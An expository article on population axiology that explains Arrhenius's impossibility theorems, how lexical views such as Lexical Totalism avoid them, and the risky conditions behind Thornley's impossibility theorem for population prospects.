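# Thornley's impossibility theorem for risky population prospects

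## Population axiology and Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, and which people. Much of it concerns population axiology, the study of how to rank possible populations by the relation "at least as good as". Such a ranking is also called a population axiology. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have proved a series of impossibility theorems in this field. Each shows that no ranking satisfies all of a short list of adequacy conditions, which are requirements that any satisfactory ranking is supposed to meet.

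In 2021, Elliott Thornley, then a doctoral student at Oxford, published an article on impossibility theorems in population ethics in volume 178 of *Philosophical Studies*. The article later became chapter 2 of his thesis, *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023). His main theorem concerns population prospects, which are options that bring about one or more populations, each with some probability. He proved that no ranking of such prospects satisfies five conditions that are each very hard to deny. Three of the conditions and the basic structure of the proof come from the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, whose own theorems leave risk aside. Teruji Thomas, in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018), and Carlson, in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015), had found that Arrhenius's theorems rest on a questionable assumption about welfare. Lexical views, on which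 enough lives of one good kind are better than any number of lives of a lesser good kind, can reject that assumption, but Thornley's theorem does not depend on it.

### Welfare, populations and the Repugnant Conclusion

A life's welfare is how good it is for the person living it, and equally good lives are at the same welfare level. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) counts a life as neutral if it is exactly as good for the person as some component of life that makes it neither better nor worse for them. For a hedonist, an experience without pleasure or pain is such a component. A life has positive welfare if it is better than a neutral life and negative welfare if it is worse. Other philosophers compare lives with nonexistence instead, and the theorems work on either definition.

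A population is a finite set of lives. Arrhenius assumes that for any welfare level and any whole number n, there could be a population of n people at that level. He calls this the No-Limit Assumption in his *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2021). The relation "at least as good as" is reflexive (every population is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). Arrhenius does not assume that the relation is complete, so there may be pairs of populations where neither is at least as good as the other. Such pairs are incommensurable. A is better than B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. All these comparisons assume that other things are equal, since populations may differ in respects besides welfare, such as whether people get what they deserve.

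The best-known difficulty for rankings of this kind is the Repugnant Conclusion, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This is the claim that, for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. Totalism, the view that the population with more total welfare is better, implies it. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion, and any population of more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each has a higher total. Averagism, which ranks populations by average welfare, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that it can rank adding a life not worth living above adding many lives that are worth living. Greaves calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. For example, if a hundred people have a welfare of 100 each, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 98.9, while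 adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it to 50.5.

In the proofs, ⟦a⟧ stands for a single life at welfare level a, and n⟦a⟧ for n lives at that level. A plus sign joins populations that have no lives in common, so X + n⟦a⟧ is X together with n further lives at a. X ≼ Y means Y is at least as good as X, and X ≺ Y means Y is better than X.

### The ladder of welfare levels

Arrhenius's proofs need only a finite selection from all the possible welfare levels, arranged in a single order. In Thornley's labelling the selection looks like this:

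ω < … < −1 < 0 < 1 < 2 < 3 < … < β < β+1 < β+2

Level ω is very negative, −1 is barely negative and 0 is neutral. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely positive, and lives at these levels are barely worth living. Levels β and above are very positive. Adjacent levels always differ only slightly. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, an April 2016 note that rebuilds all six of Arrhenius's proofs in compact form, Thomas compares this difference to the welfare a person gains from eating one gram of chocolate.

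Finite Fine-Grainedness is the assumption that a finite sequence of slight welfare differences connects any two welfare levels. The proofs need the sequence to be finite so that an argument that moves down one level at a time eventually reaches the bottom, and they need the differences to be slight so that each move looks harmless. Thomas notes a mild tension between these two requirements, since the finer the steps, the more of them it takes to get from an abominable life to an excellent one.

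In the 2011 paper, Arrhenius derives the ladder from Discreteness, the premise that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two, together with the claim that neighbouring levels differ slightly. If there is instead always a further level between any two, he replies, we could pick out a discrete selection of levels, with gaps as small as we like, and run the proofs on that. Carlson shows that this reply does not work in general. Suppose that the welfare levels correspond to all the real numbers below 0 and all those above 10, and that a difference of 10 or more is not slight. Then there is a third level between any two, but any finite ladder from the negative levels to the positive ones must include a step from below 0 to above 10, which is not slight. So the existence of the ladder is a substantive claim about welfare that needs an argument.

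The integers on the ladder show only the order of welfare levels, so level 2 need not be twice as good as level 1. Arrhenius emphasizes that his theorems assume little about how welfare is measured, and contrasts them with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking. The standard remedy for Arrow's problem is to allow comparisons of welfare between persons. Arrhenius's theorems allow these comparisons from the start, and the contradiction remains even if welfare is as measurable as length or weight. Carlson objects, rightly it seems, that the theorems assume somewhat more than Arrhenius suggests, because calling some differences in welfare slight requires comparing differences, which an ordering of lives alone does not permit.

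### The First Theorem

Arrhenius has proved six theorems about population axiologies. The first is the simplest and shows the pattern of the rest. It has three conditions.

*Egalitarian Dominance* is the condition that one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first has the same welfare level and that level is higher than anyone's in the second. For example, a population of a million people at level 3 is better than one of a million people spread across levels 1 and 2.

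*Quantity* is the condition that enough additional lives can make up for a slight loss of quality. For any number m of lives at a positive level, there is a number n of lives at the next level down, if that level is also positive, such that the n lives are at least as good as the m lives.

*Quality* is the condition that there is some number of very positive lives that is at least as good as any number of barely positive lives. This condition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.

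The proof runs as follows. Let m be a number of lives at β that satisfies Quality, so that m⟦β⟧ is at least as good as any number of lives at level 3. By Quantity there is a number n₁ such that m⟦β⟧ ≼ n₁⟦β−1⟧. Applying Quantity again, now to the n₁ lives at β−1, gives a number n₂ such that n₁⟦β−1⟧ ≼ n₂⟦β−2⟧. After β−2 applications in all, the chain arrives at level 2:

m⟦β⟧ ≼ n₁⟦β−1⟧ ≼ n₂⟦β−2⟧ ≼ … ≼ n⟦2⟧

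By Egalitarian Dominance, n⟦2⟧ ≺ n⟦3⟧. By transitivity, m⟦β⟧ ≺ n⟦3⟧, so n lives barely worth living are better than the m excellent ones. But we chose m so that no number of lives at level 3 would be better. The three conditions therefore cannot all hold.

The populations can grow at any rate along the chain, because the argument requires only that they be finite. Suppose β is 100, the chain starts with ten people, and each step down requires twice as many people as the one before. The population at level 2 is then about 3 × 10³⁰, which is enormous but finite.

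The theorem uses Finite Fine-Grainedness in the Quantity condition. As Thomas observes, Quantity is believable because each drop in welfare is small. Few people who want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would accept that greater numbers can make up for a single drop from β to 2, since that is very nearly the Repugnant Conclusion itself. The theorem is forceful because it divides this drop into smaller ones that each seem acceptable.

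### Why Arrhenius prefers the Sixth Theorem

One can answer the First Theorem by giving up Quality and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, as R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and others have recommended. Arrhenius therefore looked for a theorem that would also trouble philosophers who accept it. He replaced the Repugnant Conclusion with something worse, the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives and any number of very negative lives, there is a better population consisting of those very negative lives plus enough lives barely worth living. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one, for instance because they give suffering more weight than happiness.

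By 2003 Arrhenius had a theorem built on avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but it used a version of the Mere Addition Principle, which states that adding people with lives worth living, without changing anyone else's welfare, does not make things worse. Greaves reports that many philosophers are willing on reflection to reject that principle. The Sixth Theorem, which Arrhenius published in 2009 and more fully in 2011, replaces it with a much weaker condition. He favours this theorem because, to his knowledge, its conditions are logically weaker and intuitively more compelling than those of any other theorem in the literature. Weaker conditions make the theorem harder to escape, since rejecting a weaker condition means giving up more.

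Egalitarian Dominance carries over from the First Theorem unchanged. The other four conditions need more explanation.

*General Non-Extreme Priority* concerns trade-offs between a small loss to one person and enormous gains to others. It requires that for any welfare level a, there is a number n such that, whatever other lives the population contains, n very positive lives together with one life at a are at least as good as n barely positive lives together with one life slightly above a. Suppose that one person misses a gram of chocolate, and in exchange n people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living. The condition requires only that for some n, perhaps a vast one, this exchange does not make things worse. The number n may depend on a, but it must be the same for every background population. Some informal statements of the condition, including the one in Carlson's draft,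 let n vary with the background, and Thomas points out that the proofs then fail.

*Non-Elitism* also concerns a small loss to one person, but the gains now go to people who are worse off. Its exact form is:

For any levels a and c on the ladder with a − 1 > c, there is a number n such that, for any population X whose welfare levels all lie between c and a (inclusive), X + ⟦a⟧ + n⟦c⟧ ≼ X + (n + 1)⟦a−1⟧.

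If a = 50 and c = 10, one person drops from level 50 to 49 and n people rise from 10 to 49. All n + 1 people end up equally well off, and the best-off person loses almost nothing. Rejecting the condition here means holding that keeping one person at 50 matters more than raising any number of people from 10 to 49.

*Weak Non-Sadism* replaces the Mere Addition Principle. It requires that there be some negative level, and some number of lives at that level, such that adding any number of positive lives to a population is at least as good as adding those negative ones. The negative lives could be, for example, a million lives of unrelieved torment. A ranking can treat adding mediocre lives as bad and still satisfy this condition. Averagism violates even this weak condition. If the background population is large and happy enough, adding a million tormented people hardly changes the average, while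 adding enough people at level 1 lowers it almost to 1.

*Weak Quality Addition* rules out slightly more than the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It says that there is a number of very negative lives such that, for any population X, adding some number of very positive lives to X is at least as good as adding the very negative lives plus any number of barely positive ones. Compare adding a million people at 100 with adding a million people at −100 and many people at 1. The condition requires that some number of people at 100, though not necessarily a million, make the first addition at least as good however many people at 1 are in the second. Totalism violates this condition. In the example, the first addition contributes 100 million units of welfare, and the second contributes more once it includes over 200 million people at 1. Adding more people at 100 would raise that threshold, but enough people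 at 1 would still make the second addition better.

The Sixth Theorem states that no population axiology satisfies all five conditions.

### How the proof works

The proof first derives principles about large losses from Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, which concern slight losses. This is the only part of the proof that uses the small steps.

Non-Elitism yields a principle that Thomas calls Inequality-Averse Addition. Take any three levels x > y > z and any number of people at x. Then there is a number of people at z such that bringing both groups to y makes things no worse. To derive it, lower the people at x by one level, and for each of them raise as many people from z as Non-Elitism calls for. Everyone involved is now at x−1. Treat them as a single, larger group, lower that group by one level too, and raise a further batch of people from z to join them. After x − y rounds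 everyone is at y. (The principle tolerates other people in the background, provided that their welfare lies between z and y+1.)

General Non-Extreme Priority implies what Thomas calls Sufficient Tradeoffs. For any negative level w and any number D of people, there is a number B such that things get no worse if D people fall from level 3 to w while B people rise from 3 to β. Each person's fall consists of 3 − w slight drops. For every drop, some number of people rising from level 3 to β is enough to compensate, and B is the sum of these numbers. Since n in the original condition does not depend on the rest of the population, each compensation remains sufficient as the rest of the population changes.

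The main argument uses these two principles. Let the number D and the negative level w satisfy Weak Non-Sadism, and let B be the number that Sufficient Tradeoffs gives for D and w. Let n be any number of excellent lives. Each population below is at least as good as the one above it, and the last is strictly better.

| Population | Reason |
|---|---|
| n⟦β⟧ + (B + D)⟦3⟧ | Starting point |
| (n + B)⟦β⟧ + D⟦w⟧ | Sufficient Tradeoffs: D people fall from 3 to w, and B people rise from 3 to β |
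| (n + B)⟦β⟧ + q⟦1⟧ | Weak Non-Sadism: q lives at level 1 replace the D lives at w |
| (n + B + r)⟦2⟧ + (q − r)⟦1⟧ | Inequality-Averse Addition: n + B people fall from β to 2, and r people rise from 1 to 2 |
| (n + B + q)⟦3⟧ | Egalitarian Dominance |

Here r is the number that Inequality-Averse Addition requires, and q can be any number at least as large as r, since the surplus people stay at level 1. Let P be the B + D people at level 3 in the first row. The last row also includes B + D people at level 3, so the table shows that adding n excellent lives to P is worse than adding N lives at level 3, for every sufficiently large N. Because P does not depend on n, this is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with a fixed background population, and it is enough to prove Arrhenius's Fourth Theorem.

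The proof of the Sixth Theorem needs one more step, which adds the very negative lives. Let k lives at a very negative level v be the ones that satisfy Weak Quality Addition, and let T be the number that Sufficient Tradeoffs gives for k people falling from 3 to v. Let the background population be X = P + T⟦β⟧, and add any number n of excellent lives to it. By the previous paragraph, the resulting population, P with T + n excellent lives, is worse than P with N lives at level 3, where N can be as large as we please. Choose N larger than T + k. By Sufficient Tradeoffs, lowering k of these N people to v and raising T of them to β makes things no worse. The result is X plus k very negative lives and N − T − k lives barely worth living, and it is better than X plus n excellent lives. Since n was arbitrary, no number of excellent lives meets the requirement of Weak Quality Addition, which is a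 contradiction.

The exact conditions mention only neighbouring welfare levels, so the derivation is formally valid however far apart those levels are. But the conditions are compelling only if the gaps are slight. Carlson points out that if even one pair of neighbouring levels differs more than slightly, the exact versions of Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority no longer match the informal versions that made them attractive.

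### A correction to Weak Quality Addition

Arrhenius's 2011 paper puts the quantifiers of Weak Quality Addition in a different order. It begins with "For any population X" and then introduces the very negative level and the number of lives at that level, so both may vary with X. Thomas found that the proof does not work with this version. In the last step above, the background X contains T excellent lives, and T depends on k and v. If k and v may also depend on X, there may be no choice of them that fits the background they help to construct. Arrhenius's own proof chooses a number of very negative lives that suits one background population and then applies the condition to a larger one.

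The remedy is to fix the very negative level and the number of lives first, as in the condition given earlier. This makes the condition slightly stronger and so weakens the theorem, though the loss seems small. Thomas thinks that the provable conclusion is not much less repugnant than the one Arrhenius wanted, though he admits that the difference is not easy to understand. Thornley credits the correction to Thomas and uses the stronger condition in his own theorem.

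## How lexical views avoid Arrhenius's theorems

Roger Crisp tells a story in which an angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. The soul can live as the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and honour, and die at seventy-seven, or as an oyster, which will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a drunk person floating in a warm bath. The soul chooses Haydn. The angel, who wants to get rid of the oyster life, offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

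Many people find it intuitive that, if the oyster never gets bored, each extra day makes its life better by the same slight amount, but that no oyster life, however long, is as good as Haydn's. Even if both intuitions are right, they do not refute Finite Fine-Grainedness, because some other series of slight improvements might lead from the oyster's life to Haydn's, such as one that gives the oyster a little autonomy at a time. The assumption is false only if every series of improvements from the oyster's life to Haydn's includes at least one that is more than slight.

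Some philosophers reject the second intuition. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, notes that J. M. E. McTaggart thought a long enough oyster-like life would be better than a million years of knowledge, virtue and love. One could instead reject the first intuition by saying that each day of pleasure adds less value than the one before, and that the total never passes some limit. Nebel finds this hard to believe of a creature that has no memory and is never bored, since the second half of its life seems to add as much value as the first half.

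### Lexical Totalism

One way to respect both intuitions is to say that Haydn's life is infinitely better than the oyster's. Thornley objects that infinite values make differences in probability irrelevant. The expected value of a prospect is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Haydn's life has infinite value, then a one-in-a-hundred chance of it, with an oyster life otherwise, also has infinite expected value, so it is exactly as good as Haydn's life for certain.

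We can avoid this by representing welfare as a pair of numbers, the first for higher goods, such as autonomy, love and meaning, and the second for lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. Haydn's life is (a, 0) and the oyster's is (0, b), with a and b both positive. The certain prospect has an expected value of (a, 0), and the risky one has (0.01a, 0.99b). The certain prospect is better because its first number is greater.

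Lexical Totalism applies the same idea to populations. A life's welfare is a pair of integers (h, l), either of which may be negative. The level with the larger h is higher, and l breaks ties. A life is very positive if its h is at least some fixed positive number, here 1, and very negative if its h is at most some fixed negative number, here −1. Lives barely worth living have h = 0 and a positive l. Two levels differ slightly only if they have the same h. To compare populations, one adds up the higher goods (h) and the lower goods (l) separately within each population, then ranks the resulting pairs of totals by the same rule.

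Ten lives at (1, 0) total (10, 0), and a trillion lives at (0, 1) total (0, 1,000,000,000,000). The ten lives are better because the first number in their total is larger, and adding more lives at (0, 1) would change only the second number. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, even though it shares Totalism's central idea that more welfare is better.

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that the ordering allows (1, 0) to represent a wonderful life, even though such a life may seem to contain only a speck of some higher good. Infinitely many levels lie between (1, 0) and the neutral level (0, 0), including (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on, and also (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on. This leaves open whether any actual good behaves like this.

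Philip Kitcher described a lexical ranking in 2000, though Nebel notes that Kitcher did not defend it and thought it might be only a formal way around an impossibility theorem of his own. Thomas, in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology*, and Carlson both used such a view against Arrhenius's theorems. Carlson calls it "non-Archimedean totalism", meaning that it does not use an Archimedean scale, on which enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any other amount.

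### Why the Sixth Theorem does not apply

Lexical Totalism satisfies all five conditions of the Sixth Theorem. If everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another of the same size, the better-off population has the higher total, as Egalitarian Dominance requires. Weak Non-Sadism holds because positive lives raise the total and negative lives lower it. Weak Quality Addition holds because very positive lives raise the total's first number, very negative lives lower it, and barely positive lives don't change it. So adding one life at (1, 0) is better than adding one at (−1, 0) together with a trillion at (0, 1).

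The other two conditions weigh a slight loss for one person against gains for others. In General Non-Extreme Priority, the loser's h stays the same because the loss is slight, while the others rise from h = 0 to at least 1, so one such gain is enough to outweigh the loss. In Non-Elitism, suppose one person falls from (1, 10) to (1, 9) while others rise to (1, 9). If the others start at (0, 50), a single rise increases total h and so outweighs the loss. If they start at (1, 5), each gains four units of lower goods, which again outweighs the loss of one. If each gain is smaller than the loss, more people must gain to outweigh it.

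The proof fails when it repeats these trades. It requires lowering some people from β to 2, and later others from 3 to a very negative level, by slight steps alone. But on Lexical Totalism, slight steps down from (1, 0) lead only to (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on, which all remain higher than (0, 1). Any finite sequence of steps from excellent lives to lives barely worth living must include one that lowers h. That step is not slight, so the informal conditions do not apply to it.

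The same view satisfies every condition of the First, Fourth and Fifth Theorems.

### Inequality Aversion

The Second and Third Theorems need separate treatment because Lexical Totalism violates one of their conditions, *Inequality Aversion*. This condition is Inequality-Averse Addition without the background population. It says that for any welfare levels a > b > c and any number of people at a, moving them and enough people at c to b makes things no worse. Thomas shows that Inequality Aversion and the Mere Addition Principle together lead to the Repugnant Conclusion without a long sequence of small steps. Suppose we add a great many lives barely worth living to any number of excellent lives. We then replace this population with one of the same size in which everyone has the same welfare, slightly above that of the people added. By the two principles, neither change makes things worse, yet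 everyone's life is now barely worth living. Arrhenius's Second Theorem follows the same plan with a weaker principle in place of Mere Addition.

Thornley tests Inequality Aversion on Haydn and the oyster. Let a be Haydn's level, b the level of an oyster that lives for 100 years, and c the level of one that lives for 99. Count each oyster year as one unit of lower goods. Ten lives like Haydn's and n oyster lives of 99 years have a total of (10, 99n). If everyone has a 100-year oyster life instead, the total is (0, 100n + 1,000). Lexical Totalism ranks the first population higher for every n. To accept Inequality Aversion here, one must hold that giving enough oysters an extra year of mild pleasure makes up for losing every life like Haydn's. Someone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has little reason to accept that.

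Arrhenius admits that Inequality Aversion is not especially compelling by itself. He defends it by deriving it from Non-Elitism, but that derivation depends on Finite Fine-Grainedness. A concern for equality doesn't support the condition either. As Carlson and Thomas both point out, ordinary Totalism satisfies it while giving equality no weight, and Lexical Totalism is neutral about equality in the same way. Thomas also considers a principle from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. This principle implies Inequality Aversion if welfare totals are sums of real numbers, but not if they are sums of pairs, and Lexical Totalism satisfies Ng's principle.

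### Can one plausibly deny Finite Fine-Grainedness?

This matters only if welfare could have such a gap. The obvious objection is that autonomy, love and meaning seem to vary by small degrees. One person's life can be slightly more autonomous or meaningful than another's. If such differences change welfare only slightly, a long enough series of them leads from the oyster's life to Haydn's.

Lexical views can be defended in several ways. John Stuart Mill held that the higher pleasures depend on the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments, while the lower ones require only sensation. Because the two kinds of pleasure draw on different faculties, there need not be a smooth series connecting them. Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful or autonomous at all, rather than to what degree. The vagueness of "meaningful" need not discredit this view, just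 as the vagueness of "informed consent" does not discredit the principle that experiments on people require it.

A third answer treats the higher good as a composite. James Griffin gives a central place to lives that combine satisfying personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, the appreciation of beauty and the chance to accomplish something. Carlson develops this idea with a list of goods that includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. A life with only one or two of these can always improve slightly by gaining more of the same, but it never becomes excellent without gaining a good of a new kind. Carlson thinks that this improvement arguably cannot be arbitrarily slight. The account explains well why more pleasure alone is not enough, but it is less clear why the first trace of friendship or knowledge should make a large difference.

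Baker (2025), in *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, presses this doubt. One can imagine a series of relationships that runs from total indifference to perfect friendship, with affection, trust and commitment growing a little each time. Even if there is a cutoff somewhere between friendly acquaintance and friendship, the relationships on either side of it are much alike in value. Baker also discusses two general arguments for Finite Fine-Grainedness that a denial must answer:

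- **Pain:** add one second of pain at a time to an excellent life until it is terrible.
- **Shortening:** make an excellent life shorter, a moment at a time, until almost nothing of it is left.

The argument from pain is awkward for Lexical Totalism. If no amount of added pain changes h, then Haydn's life followed by a billion years of pain still counts as very positive. If enough pain does lower h, then some particular second of pain must lower it, and that second makes more than a slight difference.

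Baker suggests that awakening, as Theravāda Buddhism understands it, is a good that could answer both arguments. Awakening is a final insight that arrives in a single moment. An awakened person still feels pain but has no aversion to it, and on Baker's reading of Buddhism only the aversion reduces welfare. Adding pain to a life that is awakened from the start therefore does not make it worse. Shortening such a life eventually leaves a brief moment of awakening, and Baker argues that no amount of time at the stage just before awakening is only slightly worse than that moment. A plausible denial of Finite Fine-Grainedness thus requires a good that people cannot approach by degrees, that has nothing of comparable value near it, and that withstands both arguments. Baker doubts that friendship or knowledge is such a good.

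Awakening would not help lexical views enough. Baker argues that welfare levels are still finely graded among unawakened lives, so enough barely good lives could be better than any number of great but unawakened ones, which presumably include Haydn's. Negative levels also remain finely graded, because aversion and craving can vary slightly in length and intensity. Arrhenius's proof would therefore still work on the levels below the gap, unless only awakened lives count as very positive.

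None of this proves Finite Fine-Grainedness, since philosophers do not know what welfare consists of. But denying it has serious drawbacks. Baker reports that Thomas, who helped to find this way of avoiding the theorems, is not optimistic about it. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, a later paper by Thornley (2022), shows that if possible lives do differ by small amounts, a lexical view implies that, for some kind of good life, even one such life is not worse than any number of lives that are only slightly worse.

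### Baker's objection from good and bad lives

Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, gives another argument, which accepts lexical views' structure of welfare and does not appeal to risk. He asks how good and bad lives combine. He calls very positive lives heavenly and very negative ones hellish, and counts a population as good if it is better than no lives. He assumes that good lives make a population better and bad lives make it worse, that the lives two populations share do not affect how they compare, and that "better than" is transitive.

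Suppose that some number t of heavenly lives is better than any number of barely good lives. For any number of barely bad lives, enough barely good lives would outweigh them and make the whole population good. Replacing those barely good lives with the t heavenly ones makes the population better still, so t heavenly lives together with any number of barely bad lives are a good population. Now suppose that for any number of hellish lives, some larger number of barely bad lives would be worse. Then replacing those barely bad lives with the hellish ones makes the population better, so t heavenly lives together with any number of hellish lives are a good population. Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion and regards it as absurd.

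Lexical Totalism avoids it by rejecting the claim about hellish lives. On this view, a life at (−1, 0) is worse than any number at (0, −1), and two lives at (−1, 0) outweigh one at (1, 0). Baker thinks this has its own problem. There could be a series of lives that contain only pain, from a long life of agony to one second of barely noticeable discomfort, where each life is half a second shorter or slightly less painful than the one before. If hellish lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, then somewhere in the series, ten billion lives of one kind would not be worse than a single life of the kind just before it.

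Views that are lexical about both good and bad lives also imply a weaker form of the conclusion: one heavenly life together with any number of barely bad lives is not a bad population. Baker's test case has one heavenly life and ten trillion barely bad ones. If the heavenly life is at (1, 0) and each barely bad life is at (0, −1), their total on Lexical Totalism is (1, −10,000,000,000,000). The first number is positive, so Lexical Totalism implies the stronger claim that this population is good. This is hard to accept, since all but one of these people have lives worse than neutral.

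A lexical view could block Baker's argument by denying that barely good lives can outweigh barely bad ones. Baker finds this ad hoc, and it is inconsistent with Lexical Totalism, which implies that two lives at (0, 1) outweigh one at (0, −1). The best reply is to weaken the priority of higher goods. Nebel considers a rule on which one population is at least as good as another if its total of higher goods is greater by more than a threshold Δ, or if it has at least as much of both kinds of good. If Δ is 9, ten lives at (1, 0) are still better than any number at (0, 1). But the population in Baker's test case has only one unit of higher goods, so it is now incommensurable with an empty population, and no longer good.

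This reply makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it. The population is still not bad, and ten heavenly lives with any number of barely bad ones are still good. Nebel thinks a single threshold is too crude, because a gain in higher goods below the threshold cannot make up for even a tiny loss of lower goods. He goes on to consider several thresholds, and has also come to doubt that incommensurability is possible.

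The threshold also makes it harder to keep the intuition that motivated the view. If Haydn's life is better than any oyster life, then by Egalitarian Dominance a population of one Haydn is better than a population of one oyster, however long the oyster lives. With Δ at 9, the rule gives this result only if Haydn's life has more than nine units of higher goods. But then one life like Haydn's, together with ten trillion barely bad lives, is a good population again. Someone who uses the threshold to answer Baker must therefore accept that Haydn's life is only incommensurable with a long enough oyster life, not better than it.

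## Thornley's conditions on risk and the proof

A finite series of small changes in probability leads from Haydn's life to the oyster's, even if no finite series of slight losses does. The series starts with Haydn's life for certain. Next comes a 99 percent chance of Haydn's life and a 1 percent chance of the oyster's, then 98 percent and 2 percent, until after a hundred steps the oyster's life is certain. Thornley observes that expected welfare can change in small steps even where welfare itself cannot. His theorem therefore replaces slight losses with small increases in the risk of a loss that may be large.

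### Ranking risky prospects

A population prospect is trivial if it brings about one particular population with probability 1. It is non-trivial if it could bring about two or more different populations, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Arrhenius's theorems are in effect about trivial prospects. In the notation for non-trivial ones, square brackets enclose whatever is uncertain. For example, in the prospect

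[0.9⟦a⟧, 0.1⟦a−1⟧] + 5⟦2⟧

five people are at level 2 for certain, and one further person has a 90 percent chance of being at level a and a 10 percent chance of being at a−1.

Thornley assumes that the relation "at least as good as" holds between some non-trivial prospects. For example, an even chance of a million wonderful lives or a million almost wonderful ones is obviously better than a million awful lives for certain, because both possible results of the first option are better than the only result of the second. Some comparisons without this feature seem clear too. A million wonderful lives for certain seems better than a one-in-100,000 chance of a million very slightly better lives, with a million awful lives otherwise.

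He also argues that population axiology would have no practical use without this assumption. When a government minister decides whether to adopt a policy that would make childcare cheaper, neither choice is certain to result in a particular population. Someone deciding whether to have a child likewise cannot know how many children that child will have. If no non-trivial prospect were better than any other, facts about which populations are better could not guide either decision.

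The assumption is modest. Thornley (2021) points out in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, an online discussion of the result, that he does not assume completeness, so many pairs of risky prospects may be incommensurable. But the examples show only that we can rank some risky prospects. The theorem's conditions require much less obvious rankings of particular pairs, and those rankings need a separate defence.

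### A ladder with gaps

If lexical views are right about welfare, no ladder of slight differences leads from very positive levels to very negative ones. Thornley uses a different ladder, W*. It has the same labels in the same order, from ω up to β+2, but at least one pair of neighbouring levels differs more than slightly. He chooses the levels so that many of the steps are slight and none of the others is egregiously large. On Lexical Totalism, W* could be:

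(−1, 0) < (0, −1) < (0, 0) < (0, 1) < (0, 2) < (0, 3) < (1, 0) < (1, 1) < (1, 2)

Here β is 4, which stands for (1, 0), and ω is −2, which stands for (−1, 0). The ladder has gaps between levels 3 and 4 and between levels −1 and −2. It also leaves out infinitely many welfare levels, but this does not affect the proof. A ranking that satisfied the conditions for all welfare levels would also satisfy them for the levels in W*, so it is enough to show that no ranking satisfies them for the levels in W*.

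Arrhenius's exact conditions still contradict each other over W*, but they are no longer compelling at the gaps. Suppose that a life at level a includes autonomy, while lives at a−1 and c contain only sensual pleasure. Non-Elitism then requires that small gains in pleasure for enough people make up for one person's loss of autonomy, which anyone attracted to a lexical view will deny.

General Non-Extreme Priority is open to a similar doubt. Suppose a life at a+1 contains only minor harms, while a life at a contains a debilitating one. Thornley suggests that someone might deny that any number of excellent lives could make up for the debilitating harm. Lexical Totalism allows such compensation, since on the ladder above, two people rising from (0, 1) to (1, 0) outweigh one person falling from (0, −1) to (−1, 0). But a lexical view that gave absolute priority to preventing severe harms would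 reject the trade.

### The two risky conditions

*Risky Non-Elitism* is the condition that some fixed increase in one person's risk of falling from a to a−1 is never too high a price for raising enough people from a lower level c to a−1. Its exact form is:

For any levels a and c in W* with a − 1 > c, there are a number m and a probability p = 1/r, where r is a whole number, such that, for any k from 0 to 1 − p and any population X whose welfare levels all lie between c and a (inclusive),

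X + [(1−k)⟦a⟧, k⟦a−1⟧] + m⟦c⟧ ≼ X + [(1−k−p)⟦a⟧, (k+p)⟦a−1⟧] + m⟦a−1⟧

In this formula, k is the risk of falling that the person already faces, p is the added risk, and m is the number of people who gain. The quantifiers for m and p come after those for a and c, so m and p may depend on those levels. But they come before those for k and X, so the same m and p must work for every starting risk and every permitted background population. If p could depend on k, the added risks might shrink as the total grew. Additions of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on never total more than 1/2, so the loss would never become certain.

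Requiring p to have the form 1/r ensures that r equal increases bring the risk to exactly 1. This barely strengthens the condition. If a benefit to others makes up for some increase in risk, it presumably makes up for a smaller increase too, so we can reduce p to the nearest fraction of that form.

*Risky General Non-Extreme Priority* treats large gains in the same way:

For any level a in W* above ω, there are a number m and a probability p = 1/r, where r is a whole number, such that, for any k from 0 to 1 − p, any levels b and c in W* with 0 < b ≤ 3 and c ≥ β, and any population X,

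X + [(1−k)⟦a⟧, k⟦a−1⟧] + m⟦b⟧ ≼ X + [(1−k−p)⟦a⟧, (k+p)⟦a−1⟧] + m⟦c⟧

The people who gain now rise from lives barely worth living to excellent ones, and the background population may contain lives at any level. Here m and p may depend only on a.

Thornley's main defence of both conditions is that p can be as small as we like, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin had that probability of landing heads, and someone had flipped it a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang (about 4.4 × 10²⁶ flips), the chance of even one head would still be less than 10⁻⁷³. He finds it hard to deny that such a tiny increase in one person's risk is worth accepting if enough other people gain. In the example of autonomy, the others gain only sensual pleasure, but there can be as many of them as we like.

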